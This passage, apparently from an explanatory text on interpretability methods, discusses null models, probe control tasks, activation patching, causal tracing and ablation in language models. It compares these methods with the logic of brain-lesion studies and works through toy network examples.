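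The toy network that confused Sydney with Canberra illustrates non-identifiability. Restoring either layer 2 or layer 3 corrected the answer, so the restoration test can't distinguish between them, even if repeated. Méloux and colleagues prove a similar result for a tiny system with two identical pathways, either of which can produce the output alone (overdetermination). Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two pathways are equally simple. The researcher can try a different intervention or report that both explanations remain possible.

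Méloux and colleagues consider non-identifiability the root of most of the field's problems. For claims based on layer statistics, the mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed seems at least as serious. In *SYMLoc*, for example, a corrected p-value for the attention peak would only make us more certain that attention varies between prompts, not that hallucination begins at the peak.

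### How to build a null model

A null model is a system or dataset that lacks the effect being studied, and the researcher runs the same analysis on it. Suppose a probe that predicts wrong answers works best at layer 15. Several null models could test that result, and each rules out a different explanation for it.

Shuffling the labels leaves the activations unchanged but breaks their link with the outcome. The researcher retrains the probe at every layer on the shuffled labels and repeats any later steps, including the choice of the best layer. If the real probe does no better than the probes trained on shuffled labels, its score may come from chance or from its ability to fit arbitrary labels.

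*Refit the Probe* (2026) used this control on small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. On that task, probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 49.8 and 50.2 percent, with no pattern across layers, while the real probes scored almost 100 percent. If the shuffled probes had also peaked at a particular layer, the analysis would have been producing the peak. But the probe on untrained BERT would also pass this test, because the untrained model's activations carry information about the labels.

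To find out what training contributed, the researcher keeps the architecture and the prompts the same but replaces all the weights with random ones, drawn as they would be at the start of training. If the probe still works best at layer 15, the architecture and the text are enough to explain the peak. To separate what the layers add from what the starting vectors already supply, the researcher can keep the trained starting vectors and randomize only the layers, as in the geography experiment.

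Another option is to randomize only layer 15 and measure the stream right after it. If a new probe there works as well as before, the information came from earlier layers and layer 15's training added nothing. If the probe does worse, either the layer's training had helped or its random output is now obscuring information that was already there. Comparing the result with a probe on the stream just before layer 15 helps to distinguish these two explanations.

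Random rotation multiplies every activation vector at a layer by the same random matrix, chosen to preserve all lengths and angles. With two numbers per activation, (3, 4) might become (−4, 3). The distances between the prompts' activations don't change, but information that was in one number is now spread over many. This makes random rotation a good test of a claim that an individual unit has a special role.

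It is a poor test of an ordinary linear probe. Such a probe multiplies the activations x by a set of weights w and adds up the results. If Q is the rotation, then

(Qw) · (Qx) = w · x,

so a probe retrained on the rotated activations can reach the same accuracy as before. A researcher who treated rotation as the null here would wrongly dismiss a real finding.

Whichever null model the researcher uses, its results give a p-value directly. With B random draws,

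p = (1 + number of draws that score at least as high as the real model) / (B + 1).

If the real model were another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores. With 20 draws, its chance of coming first would be 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 draws are enough to get p below 0.05 if the real model beats all of them. If even one draw matches it, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095. With 100 draws, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

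Testing 32 layers separately would require at least 639 random networks to get below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0016. Twenty are enough if the researcher instead compares the real model's highest layer score with the highest score from each random network. Some layers may score higher than others in every network, so the researcher should first use the real model and all 20 random networks to put the layers on a common scale. None of this requires training a language model, and Méloux and colleagues note that several null models need no more than one extra pass through the network.

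### Control tasks

The idea of training a probe on meaningless labels predates the salmon comparison. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a probe might succeed by memorizing words. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared. A probe could learn these labels only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label.

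They defined selectivity as the difference between the two accuracies in percentage points, unlike the ratio used earlier for failures and successes. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, for a selectivity of 26. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. Its selectivity was only 4.5 because it was far better at memorizing but barely better at the real task.

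They then compared ELMo's two main layers with an untrained version of the network, using the linear probe.

| | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| Layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Probe accuracy is higher in layer 1, but selectivity is higher in layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which lets the probe rely on memorized words. If the question was where the network represents grammar, someone looking only at accuracy would have picked the wrong layer. Layer 2 is also barely more accurate than the untrained network, although its probe seems to work differently.

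*Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, but they have weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, while the control task gives it the same label every time. The control therefore rewards pure memorization and doesn't resemble real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe, which scored 74 percent on the control task. It was the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Control tasks also rest on the assumption that the network's activations hold nothing useful for predicting random labels. That assumption is too strong, because each label depends on the word and the activations reveal the word.

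### Is an untrained network too easy to beat?

One objection to using random weights as a baseline is that nobody thinks an untrained network hallucinates in any interesting sense. Beating that baseline shows only that training changed something, which we already knew. Méloux and colleagues largely agree, and call the removal of salmon-like results "a very low bar".

The peak in layers 2 to 4 in *SYMLoc* could pass the test even if it had nothing to do with hallucination. A network with random weights would probably spread its attention fairly evenly, so no attention sink would form and the curve across layers would be almost flat. The trained models' peak would then be higher than any in the 20 random networks. But that difference would come from training, which also taught the models to answer many questions correctly.

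In other cases, the random network is hard to beat. BERT's early layers failed to beat it on parts of speech, but Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that those layers lack the information, because much of it was already in the words and remained after passing through random layers. The comparison measures what training added, so a researcher who only wants to build a detector for wrong answers may not need it.

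The best comparison for testing a claim about where a failure originates is a case that matches the failing one in everything except the failure. For *SYMLoc*, comparing with correctly answered questions or with ordinary words, as suggested earlier, would be more informative than comparing with a model that has random weights. A partly trained version of the model could also be used, since it may already have attention sinks but store fewer facts.

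Exploratory work doesn't need most of this. Méloux and colleagues exempt studies that aim to generate hypotheses, and a chart of attention by layer is a reasonable way to find one. The claim that hallucinations originate in layers 2 to 4 goes further. It implies that changing those layers would change the answers, which even a perfect null model for the attention peak can't test.

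## Activation patching: moving activations between runs

Researchers use activation patching to test whether changing a layer would change a model's answer. They copy activations from one run of the model into another and observe the output. Unlike a brain scan, patching sets the activations directly, as Weichwald and colleagues' definition of a cause requires.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual steps:

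1. Choose two similar prompts with different answers, such as "The Louvre is in" (Paris) and "The Colosseum is in" (Rome).
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. This is the donor run.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the activations at one chosen place, such as the output of one layer's MLP, with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" have moved.
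5. Repeat for every other place of interest.

The choice of prompts limits what the researcher can find. Both prompts here are English sentences about where a landmark stands, so a component that only handles English does the same thing in both runs, and patching it changes nothing. If the donor prompt were "Il Colosseo è dentro", the experiment would instead show where the model represents the language of the prompt.

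### Tracing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a version called causal tracing, which needs only one prompt. The model first reads a sentence about the Space Needle normally and predicts "Seattle". In a second run, the researchers add random noise to the starting vectors of the words "The Space Needle", which usually destroys the answer. In a third run they add the same noise but restore the clean activations at one token and one layer. The effect of restoring them is

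effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

where P is the probability of the right answer. Facts differ in how much probability the noise removes, so Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, divide by that amount:

normalized effect = [P(restored) − P(corrupted)] / [P(clean) − P(corrupted)]

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original probability. In their Space Needle example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. If restoring some layer raised the corrupted run's probability to 0.40 (an invented figure), the normalized effect would be 0.399 / 0.922, or 0.43.

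Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

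An average curve can hide a lot of variation. When Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts separately in another model, GPT-J, many peaked outside the early-to-middle layers that the average pointed to, some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. (They also found tracing a poor guide to which layer to edit.)

### Restoring and corrupting

Causal tracing restores clean activations in a corrupted run. A researcher can also do the reverse, copying corrupted activations into a clean run to see which ones break the answer. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, restoring tests whether the activations are sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and corrupting tests whether they are necessary to maintain it. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) labels two of its three patching modes the same way; the third sets a component's output to zero.

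The two tests can disagree. Suppose component C produces the answer using signals from A and B.

| | C needs both A and B | C needs only one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A in the corrupted run | Still wrong | Right |
| Corrupt A in the clean run | Wrong | Still right |

Restoring components one at a time will miss A and B when C requires both. Corrupting them one at a time will miss A and B when either is enough for C, which is called overdetermination.

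"Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning here. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by predicting "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's output brings back "Prize", even though the head and both input words are still corrupted, because the saved output already reflects the earlier clean computation. Similarly, restoring layer 25 could correct a wrong answer that began with an error in layer 3, because the error did not occur in the donor run.

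Path patching can sometimes separate an earlier cause from a later one. The researcher sends a component's patched output to only one later component, while the rest receive its unpatched output. In the toy network that confused Canberra with Sydney, restoring either layer 2 or layer 3 gave the right answer, Canberra. The answer is still Canberra when layer 2's restored output goes only to layer 3, but it is Sydney when that output skips layer 3. So layer 2 affects the answer only by supplying a cue that layer 3 uses.

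### What a curve across layers means

Suppose a researcher replaces the whole residual stream after layer 5, at every token position, with the donor run's. Every later layer then works only with the donor's activations, so the model produces exactly the donor's output. The same is true at any other layer. The normalized effect is therefore 1 everywhere, and the flat curve can't show where a failure began.

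Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove this for prompts that have the same length and matching positions. The toy network shows how the result changes when the researcher replaces the stream at only one position. Here the correctly spelled prompt is the donor, and the table gives Canberra's final lead over Sydney. (It assumes that "capital" and "capitol" take up the same number of tokens.)

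| Stream replaced after | At every position | Only at "is" |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Layer 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Layer 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The right-hand column has a step at layer 2 because information about the spelling reaches the word "is" at that layer. A curve for one position shows at which layers useful information is present there. At the last position, the curve must reach 1 by the final layer, since the model computes its prediction from that position. Meng and colleagues therefore described the strong effects they found there as unsurprising and gave more weight to those at the subject's last token.

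The effect of a patch depends on which positions it replaces. Tanyel and Ayvaz used pairs of film reviews that differed in two words. Replacing the stream at either word in layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as replacing it at every position, because the model could still read the other word. In another model, replacing the stream at both words in layer 15 moved the answer 122 percent of the distance to the donor's, so the patched run gave a more extreme answer than either review did on its own.

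Patching only what one layer adds to the residual stream is a narrower test of that layer, though its output still depends on the layers before it.

### High effects in early layers

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, used patching to explain a difference in how models treat their users. They had GPT-4 rewrite real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One style used more hedges and tag questions such as "don't you think?", which earlier research associates with women's language, and the other was more direct. Models tended to answer the hedged requests with plainer, less formal documents.

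To find the layers responsible, the researchers replaced Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's activations on the hedged version of a prompt with those from the direct version, one layer at a time, for 1,034 pairs of prompts. They measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the patch, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The divergence averaged 6.4 to 6.6 in layers 0 to 7, 5.9 at layer 15 and 5.4 at layer 22. The researchers concluded that layers 0 to 7 make the strongest causal contributions.

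That conclusion depends on which activations the researchers replaced, and the paper describes them only as the activations "at a given layer". It doesn't name the token positions, or say whether the researchers replaced the whole stream or only what the layer added. If they had patched only the last position, the effects should have been small in the early layers, where little information from earlier in the prompt has reached that position. The effects were largest in those layers, so the researchers probably patched many positions. In that case, a high, nearly flat curve is roughly what we should expect from the full-stream argument, wherever the model does the important computation.

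The curve falls by 17 percent between layers 0 and 22, which wouldn't happen if the full stream were replaced exactly. But the rewritten prompts differ in length. One pair asks for a visa letter with "Write a cover letter" in the direct version and "Could you possibly help us out by drafting a cover letter" in the other. Copying activations position by position would put many of them in the wrong place. This could disturb the output more at early layers, because more layers remain to process the mismatch.

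The paper's measure can't distinguish such a disturbance from a real transfer of style, because it records how far the output moved but not in which direction. The paper doesn't report the KL divergence between the model's ordinary outputs on the two prompts, which would be a useful reference. If that were around 2, a value of 6.5 after patching would suggest that the patch had mostly disrupted the model. Measuring how close the patched output came to the donor's would be better still.

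The patching experiment also covered only the next token, while the difference in style appeared over whole documents. These limitations make the case for locating the cause in layers 0 to 7 weak, but they don't cast doubt on the finding that models respond differently to the two styles.

### A failure needs a successful run

Causal tracing starts with a run in which the model answers correctly and then corrupts the input, so the researcher always has a clean run to copy activations from. When a model fails on its own, the researcher has to find a successful run to copy from, and that choice determines which difference between the two runs patching will trace.

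In the toy network, patching with the correctly spelled prompt as donor traces the failure to layers 2 and 3. Suppose instead that the donor is "Oz's capitol is", which keeps the misspelling, and that layer 1 has no bias towards Sydney when it reads "Oz". The donor's lead is 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, so the network answers Canberra. Copying layer 1's contribution from this run corrects the failing run, while copying layer 2's or layer 3's changes nothing. The choice of donor therefore determines which layers look like the origin of the failure.

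A good donor should therefore differ from the failing run as little as possible, apart from the suspected cause. Convenient pairs often differ in other ways too. *reward-lens* is designed for reward models, which score other models' answers, and it pairs an answer people preferred with one they didn't. Two such answers may differ in accuracy, length and tone at once, and any of these differences could produce a large patching effect.

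Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, patched activations within the failing run, so they did not need a successful run as a donor. They studied questions that take two steps, such as finding the spouse of a song's performer. A model might identify the performer so late that too few layers remain to look up the spouse. Their method, back-patching, inserts activations from a later layer at an earlier one, which gives the model more layers to finish answering. In the LLaMA models, this worked more often at the prompt's last token than at the token where the model resolves the first step, so the researchers suggested that failures were more common at the later stage.

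Back-patching supports the idea that the model ran out of layers, but extra processing might also help with other problems. A model with 40 layers has 780 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, so if a question counts as repaired whenever any pair works, some repairs may be luck. A search of the same size using activations from unrelated prompts would show how many.

### How much the settings matter

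Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated known experiments with different settings and often got different maps. To test the effect of the kind of corruption, they compared random noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. In GPT-2 XL, noise gave a clear peak for MLPs around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with swapped subjects, which barely stood out.

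Zhang and Nanda suspected that adding noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms as well as removing information, because the model was not trained on such inputs. Their evidence came from sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is Mary. Certain attention heads normally copy the right name to the output, and they gave "Mary" 58 percent of their attention. When the researchers swapped the second "John" for "Mary", the heads worked normally and their attention to the two names reversed. With noise added to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention, with 26 percent on "Mary" and 21 percent on "John". Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but recommend swapping words rather than adding noise where possible.

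The choice of words to corrupt also affected the results. When the researchers corrupted only the second "John", patching found at most one of the three main name-copying heads. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", almost every version of the method found all three.

The choice of metric can change the result as much as the choice of corruption. If we measure the log odds of "Seattle", ln[P / (1 − P)], instead of its probability in the Space Needle example, the clean, corrupted and restored values become 2.48, −6.91 and −0.41, and the normalized effect rises from 0.43 to 0.69. If patching a layer raised the probability to only 0.05, the normalized effect would be 0.05 on the probability scale but 0.42 in log odds.

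Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which is the right answer's raw score minus a chosen wrong answer's. They found that the effects at the subject's last token were 1.2 times those at its middle tokens with this measure, and 4.3 times with probability. The importance of the last token in Meng and colleagues' account therefore depends partly on the measure. Heimersheim and Nanda also favour the logit difference, but warn that a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can lower the wrong answer's score, which looks like a partial repair, so it helps to check the two scores separately.

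Finally, Meng and colleagues patched several neighbouring MLPs at once. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching the same layers one by one and adding up the effects. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, patching them together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects. The layers may work together, or patching several may stop corrupted information from flowing between them. Either way, the peak reflects the effect of patching the whole window, and patching single layers gave only a weak peak at layer 15.

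### Patching one direction

Some researchers patch only part of an activation vector, hoping to isolate a single concept. One method, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can work through a pathway the model wasn't using.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, (4, 0) in the succeeding run and (0, 0) in the failing one. Later layers use only the second number, which is the same in both runs, so replacing the whole activation has no effect on the answer. But suppose we patch only along the diagonal, the direction in which both numbers rise equally. The diagonal part of (4, 0) is (2, 2), so the failing run's activation becomes (2, 2). The second number is now 2, a value it had in neither run, and the answer may change.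 Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the John and Mary task, where a trained direction seemed to carry important information in an MLP that contributes almost nothing to the answer.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would accept. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

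Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a test that doesn't require settling this dispute. They compare the effect of patching the learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. In the example above, patching the diagonal raises the second number by 2, patching the perpendicular direction lowers it by 2, and patching the whole state leaves it unchanged. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. So a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the answer in the opposite direction. On the film reviews, DAS moved the answer three times as far as replacing the model's entire final state did. When they retrained the direction to match the whole-state effect instead of maximizing the right answer, most of the excess disappeared.

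Their results inside the network are more worrying for claims about location. Across six small models, they found 4,630 places where patching the whole state had no clear effect, but DAS produced an effect at 4,300 of them. A map made with DAS alone would therefore mark many places where the models' own activations make no detectable difference.

### Benchmark scores

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduces a benchmark for comparing localization methods, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition based on it. In one track, each method had to pick out a circuit, a small set of components and connections that carries out a task. The organisers left the circuit intact and replaced all other activations with those from a different prompt. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer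 remained, for circuits containing between 0.1 and 50 percent of the network. A score of 0 means circuits of every size matched the full model.

| Method | John and Mary task, GPT-2 | John and Mary task, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching (a fast approximation of patching) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
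| The same, with averaged gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Keeping only connections with stable effects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | not entered |
| Scoring whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | not entered | not entered |

Most methods did far better than chance, but Arad and colleagues found that none was clearly best. On the same task, scoring whole paths worked almost perfectly in GPT-2 but did little better than chance in Qwen-2.5. Researchers can't assume that a method that works in one model will work in another.

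The other track tested how well methods find where a model represents a particular variable, such as the country a city is in. Patching had to change that variable and produce the expected answer. In Llama-3.1, averaged over layers, replacing the whole vector worked 47 percent of the time, DAS 58 percent and a new non-linear version of DAS 70 percent. A method can legitimately beat replacing the whole vector, because that also changes attributes that should stay the same, such as the city's language. But Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear methods are flexible enough to find variables the model doesn't contain, and call for more controls.

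Both tracks used only model-task pairs with at least 75 percent accuracy. The scores therefore measure how well these methods locate the mechanisms a model uses on tasks it usually gets right. The methods could perform quite differently when tracing wrong answers.

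## Ablation and the record of brain lesions

Ablation, which removes a component's contribution, doesn't need a successful run to copy from. For any chosen measure, such as Canberra's lead over Sydney or the share of questions a model answers correctly,

effect = measure after ablation − measure before ablation.

Neurologists have reasoned this way about brain damage since the nineteenth century, long before anyone could scan a working brain. But a researcher who removes a component from a network has to put something in its place, because later layers compute with whatever numbers they receive.

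### What replaces the missing component

Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. Resampling ablation replaces it with the component's output on another prompt, drawn at random from that set, and researchers usually average the effect over many draws. This is equivalent to activation patching with a randomly chosen source prompt.

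The choice can reverse the conclusion. In the toy network's failing run, on the prompt "Australia's capitol is", Canberra's lead ends at −1.5. The table shows the final lead after ablating each layer, assuming the reference set contains only this question, with "capital" spelled correctly in 80 percent of the prompts.

| Layer ablated | Zero | Mean | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
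| Layer 2 | −2 | 1.5 | 1.5 in 80% of draws, −1.5 in the rest |
| Layer 3 | −1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 in 80% of draws, −1.5 in the rest |

Only layer 1 matters under zero ablation, and only layers 2 and 3 matter under mean ablation. Mean and resampling ablation remove only what varies across the reference set. Layer 1 lowers Canberra's lead by 2 on every prompt in that set, so replacing its output with the average changes nothing. The average output of layers 2 and 3 is mostly what they produce when the spelling is correct, so the replacement supplies the cue or correction that was missing. With a reference set about other countries, mean ablation would presumably have found layer 1 too. An ablation result therefore means little unless the researcher says which prompts supplied the replacement.

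Ablation can also put the network into a state that no prompt produces. Suppose a layer adds between 9 and 11 to some number on every prompt, and later layers depend on getting about 10. Setting the layer's output to zero could disrupt computations that don't depend on whether it adds 9 or 11. Real models may contain extreme cases, such as the layer where Shi and colleagues saw the first token's activations surge before the attention sink formed. Zeroing that layer would probably disturb attention on every prompt.

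Mean ablation keeps the usual 10, but an average can also be unnatural. Layer 3 of the toy network adds either 0 or 3, never the 2.4 that mean ablation gives it. Resampling uses only outputs that the component produces, but it combines them with a residual stream from a different prompt. If the replacement output came from a prompt about France, it may push the model towards "Paris" as well as removing the information about Australia.

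### Dissociations, and a chip that plays Donkey Kong

Brain damage usually impairs several abilities at once, so neurologists look for contrasts between them. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) defines a dissociation as a case where a lesion impairs function A but leaves function B intact. This is suggestive, but A may just be the harder task, and damage almost anywhere might then impair it first. A double dissociation adds a lesion in another area that impairs B and spares A, and difficulty alone can't explain both results.

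The same design works for layers. Suppose ablating layer 8 lowers a model's accuracy on questions containing "not" from 80 to 40 percent but leaves its arithmetic accuracy at 80 percent. If ablating layer 20 has the opposite effect, the two abilities depend on the two layers to different degrees.

Even so, calling layer 8 the negation layer would be a mistake. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience's methods to a simulation of the chip in an early Atari games console, which engineers understand completely. They removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). Of the chip's 3,510 transistors, 1,565 made no difference when removed, 1,560 stopped all three games, and about 385 stopped some games but not others.

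Jonas and Kording found that disabling certain individual transistors in a chip stopped only one video game. A neurologist could have reported this as a double dissociation and concluded that one transistor was for Donkey Kong and another for Space Invaders. Jonas and Kording call this reading "grossly misleading", because a transistor does a small job, such as helping to add two numbers, and no part of the chip is devoted to a game. Presumably one game needed that job in order to start and the others didn't. They suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of running a whole game. For language models, this is an argument for testing ablations on narrow tasks rather than on something like answering questions truthfully, which is closer to a whole game.

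Someone who had tested only Donkey Kong would have found that it needed all 1,560 of the transistors whose removal stopped every game. These would have made up at least four-fifths of the transistors found necessary. Ablating a layer can likewise have a large effect on one task because the model needs that layer for everything, so a large effect doesn't show that the layer is specific to that task.

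Ablation can be especially misleading in studies of failures, because a model that can no longer answer at all also stops giving wrong answers. A model might answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, invent answers to 300 and decline the other 100. If zeroing an early layer makes it produce 5 invented answers and 995 strings of gibberish, its hallucination rate falls from 30 percent to 0.5 percent. A researcher who reported only that drop could claim to have found the source of the hallucinations. To rule out general damage, the researcher needs to report how many correct answers remain and how the same ablation affects unrelated tasks.

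### Damage that follows the blood vessels

Neurologists can't choose where a stroke does damage, and because strokes follow arteries, damage to one spot tends to come with damage to the same neighbouring spots across patients. The standard way of mapping lesions ignores this pattern because it tests each voxel separately for whether patients with damage there are more likely to have a given deficit.

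Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014, *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*) measured the resulting error using real scans of 581 stroke patients and invented deficits, because nobody knows the location of a real function well enough to check against. For each of 90,469 voxels, they supposed that some ability depended on that voxel alone, counted every patient whose stroke included it as impaired, and ran the standard test. The centre of the region the test identified was on average 15.7 mm from the true voxel, far enough to put a function in the wrong lobe. The errors followed the branches of the arteries. More patients wouldn't reduce them, because the new patients' arteries have the same layout.

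The test did worse when an ability depended on two areas. Mah and colleagues simulated a deficit that usually occurred when a patient lost a fifth of either area, one in the frontal lobe and the other in the parietal lobe. The resulting map was centred between them, in the temporal lobe. Other researchers had proposed that part of the temporal lobe as the site of spatial neglect, in which patients ignore one side of space. The simulation shows how they could have found that location even if the critical areas were elsewhere, though it doesn't prove them wrong.

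A classifier that analysed all the voxels together recovered both areas. Later simulations in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* also favoured methods that analyse regions jointly. However, Mah and colleagues warn that such methods need hundreds or thousands of patients and may struggle with more than two critical areas.

Ablating one layer at a time avoids this problem because the neighbouring layers stay intact. The problem returns when researchers remove layers in fixed blocks. If they always remove layers 10 to 14 together, no amount of data can show which of them mattered. Overlapping blocks help because researchers can then remove layer 12 in some runs while keeping layer 10.

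### The dispute over lesion network mapping

Strokes in different parts of the brain can cause the same symptom. Lesion network mapping, introduced in 2015, tries to explain this by looking for a network that the damaged areas share. Researchers mark each patient's lesion on a map of functional connections in healthy brains, list the regions connected to it, and look for regions connected to most of the lesions, for example at least 75 percent. *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) reports that more than 200 papers have used the method and that at least seven clinical trials are under way.

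In January 2026, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues observed in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* that the method had produced very similar networks for addiction, depression, psychosis and epilepsy. Their mathematical analysis suggested that every condition would eventually give nearly the same map, because every map comes from the same set of healthy connections. Some brain regions are hubs with connections almost everywhere. If a hub is connected to 80 percent of the places where a lesion could occur, on average 80 percent of randomly placed lesions will be connected to it, which is enough to pass a 75 percent threshold.

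Two leading users of the method, Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, replied that they already test a map's specificity by comparing it with maps for other conditions, and that a reanalysis of their data supported them. Van den Heuvel told Askham that extra tests couldn't overcome the method's reliance on a single set of connections. Fox conceded that his group had never published clear instructions for the analysis, so others could easily have missed how important the specificity test was.

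Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, tested the method against a null model. They moved each lesion to random places in the brain, keeping its size and shape, and redrew the map 10,000 times. A region counted only if its overlap was higher than random placement would produce there, so hubs had to meet a higher standard. Some regions survived in the maps for visual deficits (40 lesions), amnesia (43) and stuttering (20), and those for visual deficits were in the visual system, as expected. No regions survived for migraine, for 100 lesions mixed from ten conditions, or for 100 artificial lesions, although all three had shown high overlap before the test. The migraine result may only reflect the small sample of 11 lesions, but the other two are good evidence that the simple overlap map can show a network where none exists.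 The critics therefore seem to be right about that map, though some real information seems to survive a better comparison, as the defenders argue.

Even the surviving regions are connected to the lesions only by correlation. Hirabayashi (2026), in *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals*, points out that such a map can't show which pathway causes the symptom, or whether a doctor should stimulate or suppress that pathway.

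An ablation study can produce the same kind of hub. Suppose a researcher ablates many different heads and finds that layers 25 to 30 change their output each time. Those layers might carry out the behaviour in question, or they might respond to any disturbance upstream. Random disturbances of the same size would show how much change to expect from disturbance alone.

### A sudden loss of input

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found, in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, that temporary inactivation can mislead in a different way from a permanent lesion, even though it gives the brain no time to reorganise. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Earlier work had shown that rats can still do this after losing their motor cortex. But when the researchers used a drug to silence part of the motor cortex in five trained rats, performance collapsed,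 even though the drug reached far less tissue than the lesions had destroyed. They later removed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days afterwards it performed as well as before.

They used songbirds to find out why. In zebra finches, a brain area called Nif sends signals to another, HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. Five birds with permanent damage to Nif sang normally when they resumed singing two days later. Five others, with Nif temporarily silenced, produced something like the babbling of young birds. The researchers then destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. Activity in HVC dropped at once and some of the first songs were badly degraded, but both recovered within days.

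The birds did not need to relearn the song, so HVC had apparently stored it all along. HVC depended on Nif for a normal level of input, and without that input it couldn't function until it had readjusted.

Every ablation in a network is sudden, and because the weights are fixed, later layers can't readjust to the missing input however long the researcher waits. Zeroing a layer can therefore disrupt an ability that is stored elsewhere, as silencing Nif did. Mean ablation partly fixes this by preserving the usual level of input while removing information specific to the prompt. A researcher could also briefly retrain the network without the layer, but if the ability came back, the network might have learned a new way to do the task. Otchy and colleagues could rule out relearning because their animals recovered without practice.

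### When removing a layer changes nothing

The opposite problem arises when two pathways can do the same job. In monkeys, the frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain can both trigger rapid eye movements. Bell and Bultitude report that permanent damage to either one causes only temporary difficulties, while damage to both causes lasting ones. Someone who studied only the lasting effects of single lesions would conclude that neither structure matters.

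But the second pathway apparently needs time to take over fully. When researchers temporarily inactivated the colliculus and electrically stimulated the frontal eye field, they got an eye movement only about half the time, and it often landed in the wrong place.

A new toy network shows how overdetermination hides the layers responsible for a wrong answer. Canberra leads Sydney by 1 before layer 3 acts. Layers 1 and 2 both read the word "Australia", and each adds 1 to a "famous city" signal. Layer 3 subtracts 3 from Canberra's lead if the signal is at least 1.

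| Layers zeroed | Signal | Canberra's final lead | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −2 | Sydney |
| Layer 1 | 1 | −2 | Sydney |
| Layer 2 | 1 | −2 | Sydney |
| Layers 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | Canberra |
| Layer 3 | 2 | 1 | Canberra |

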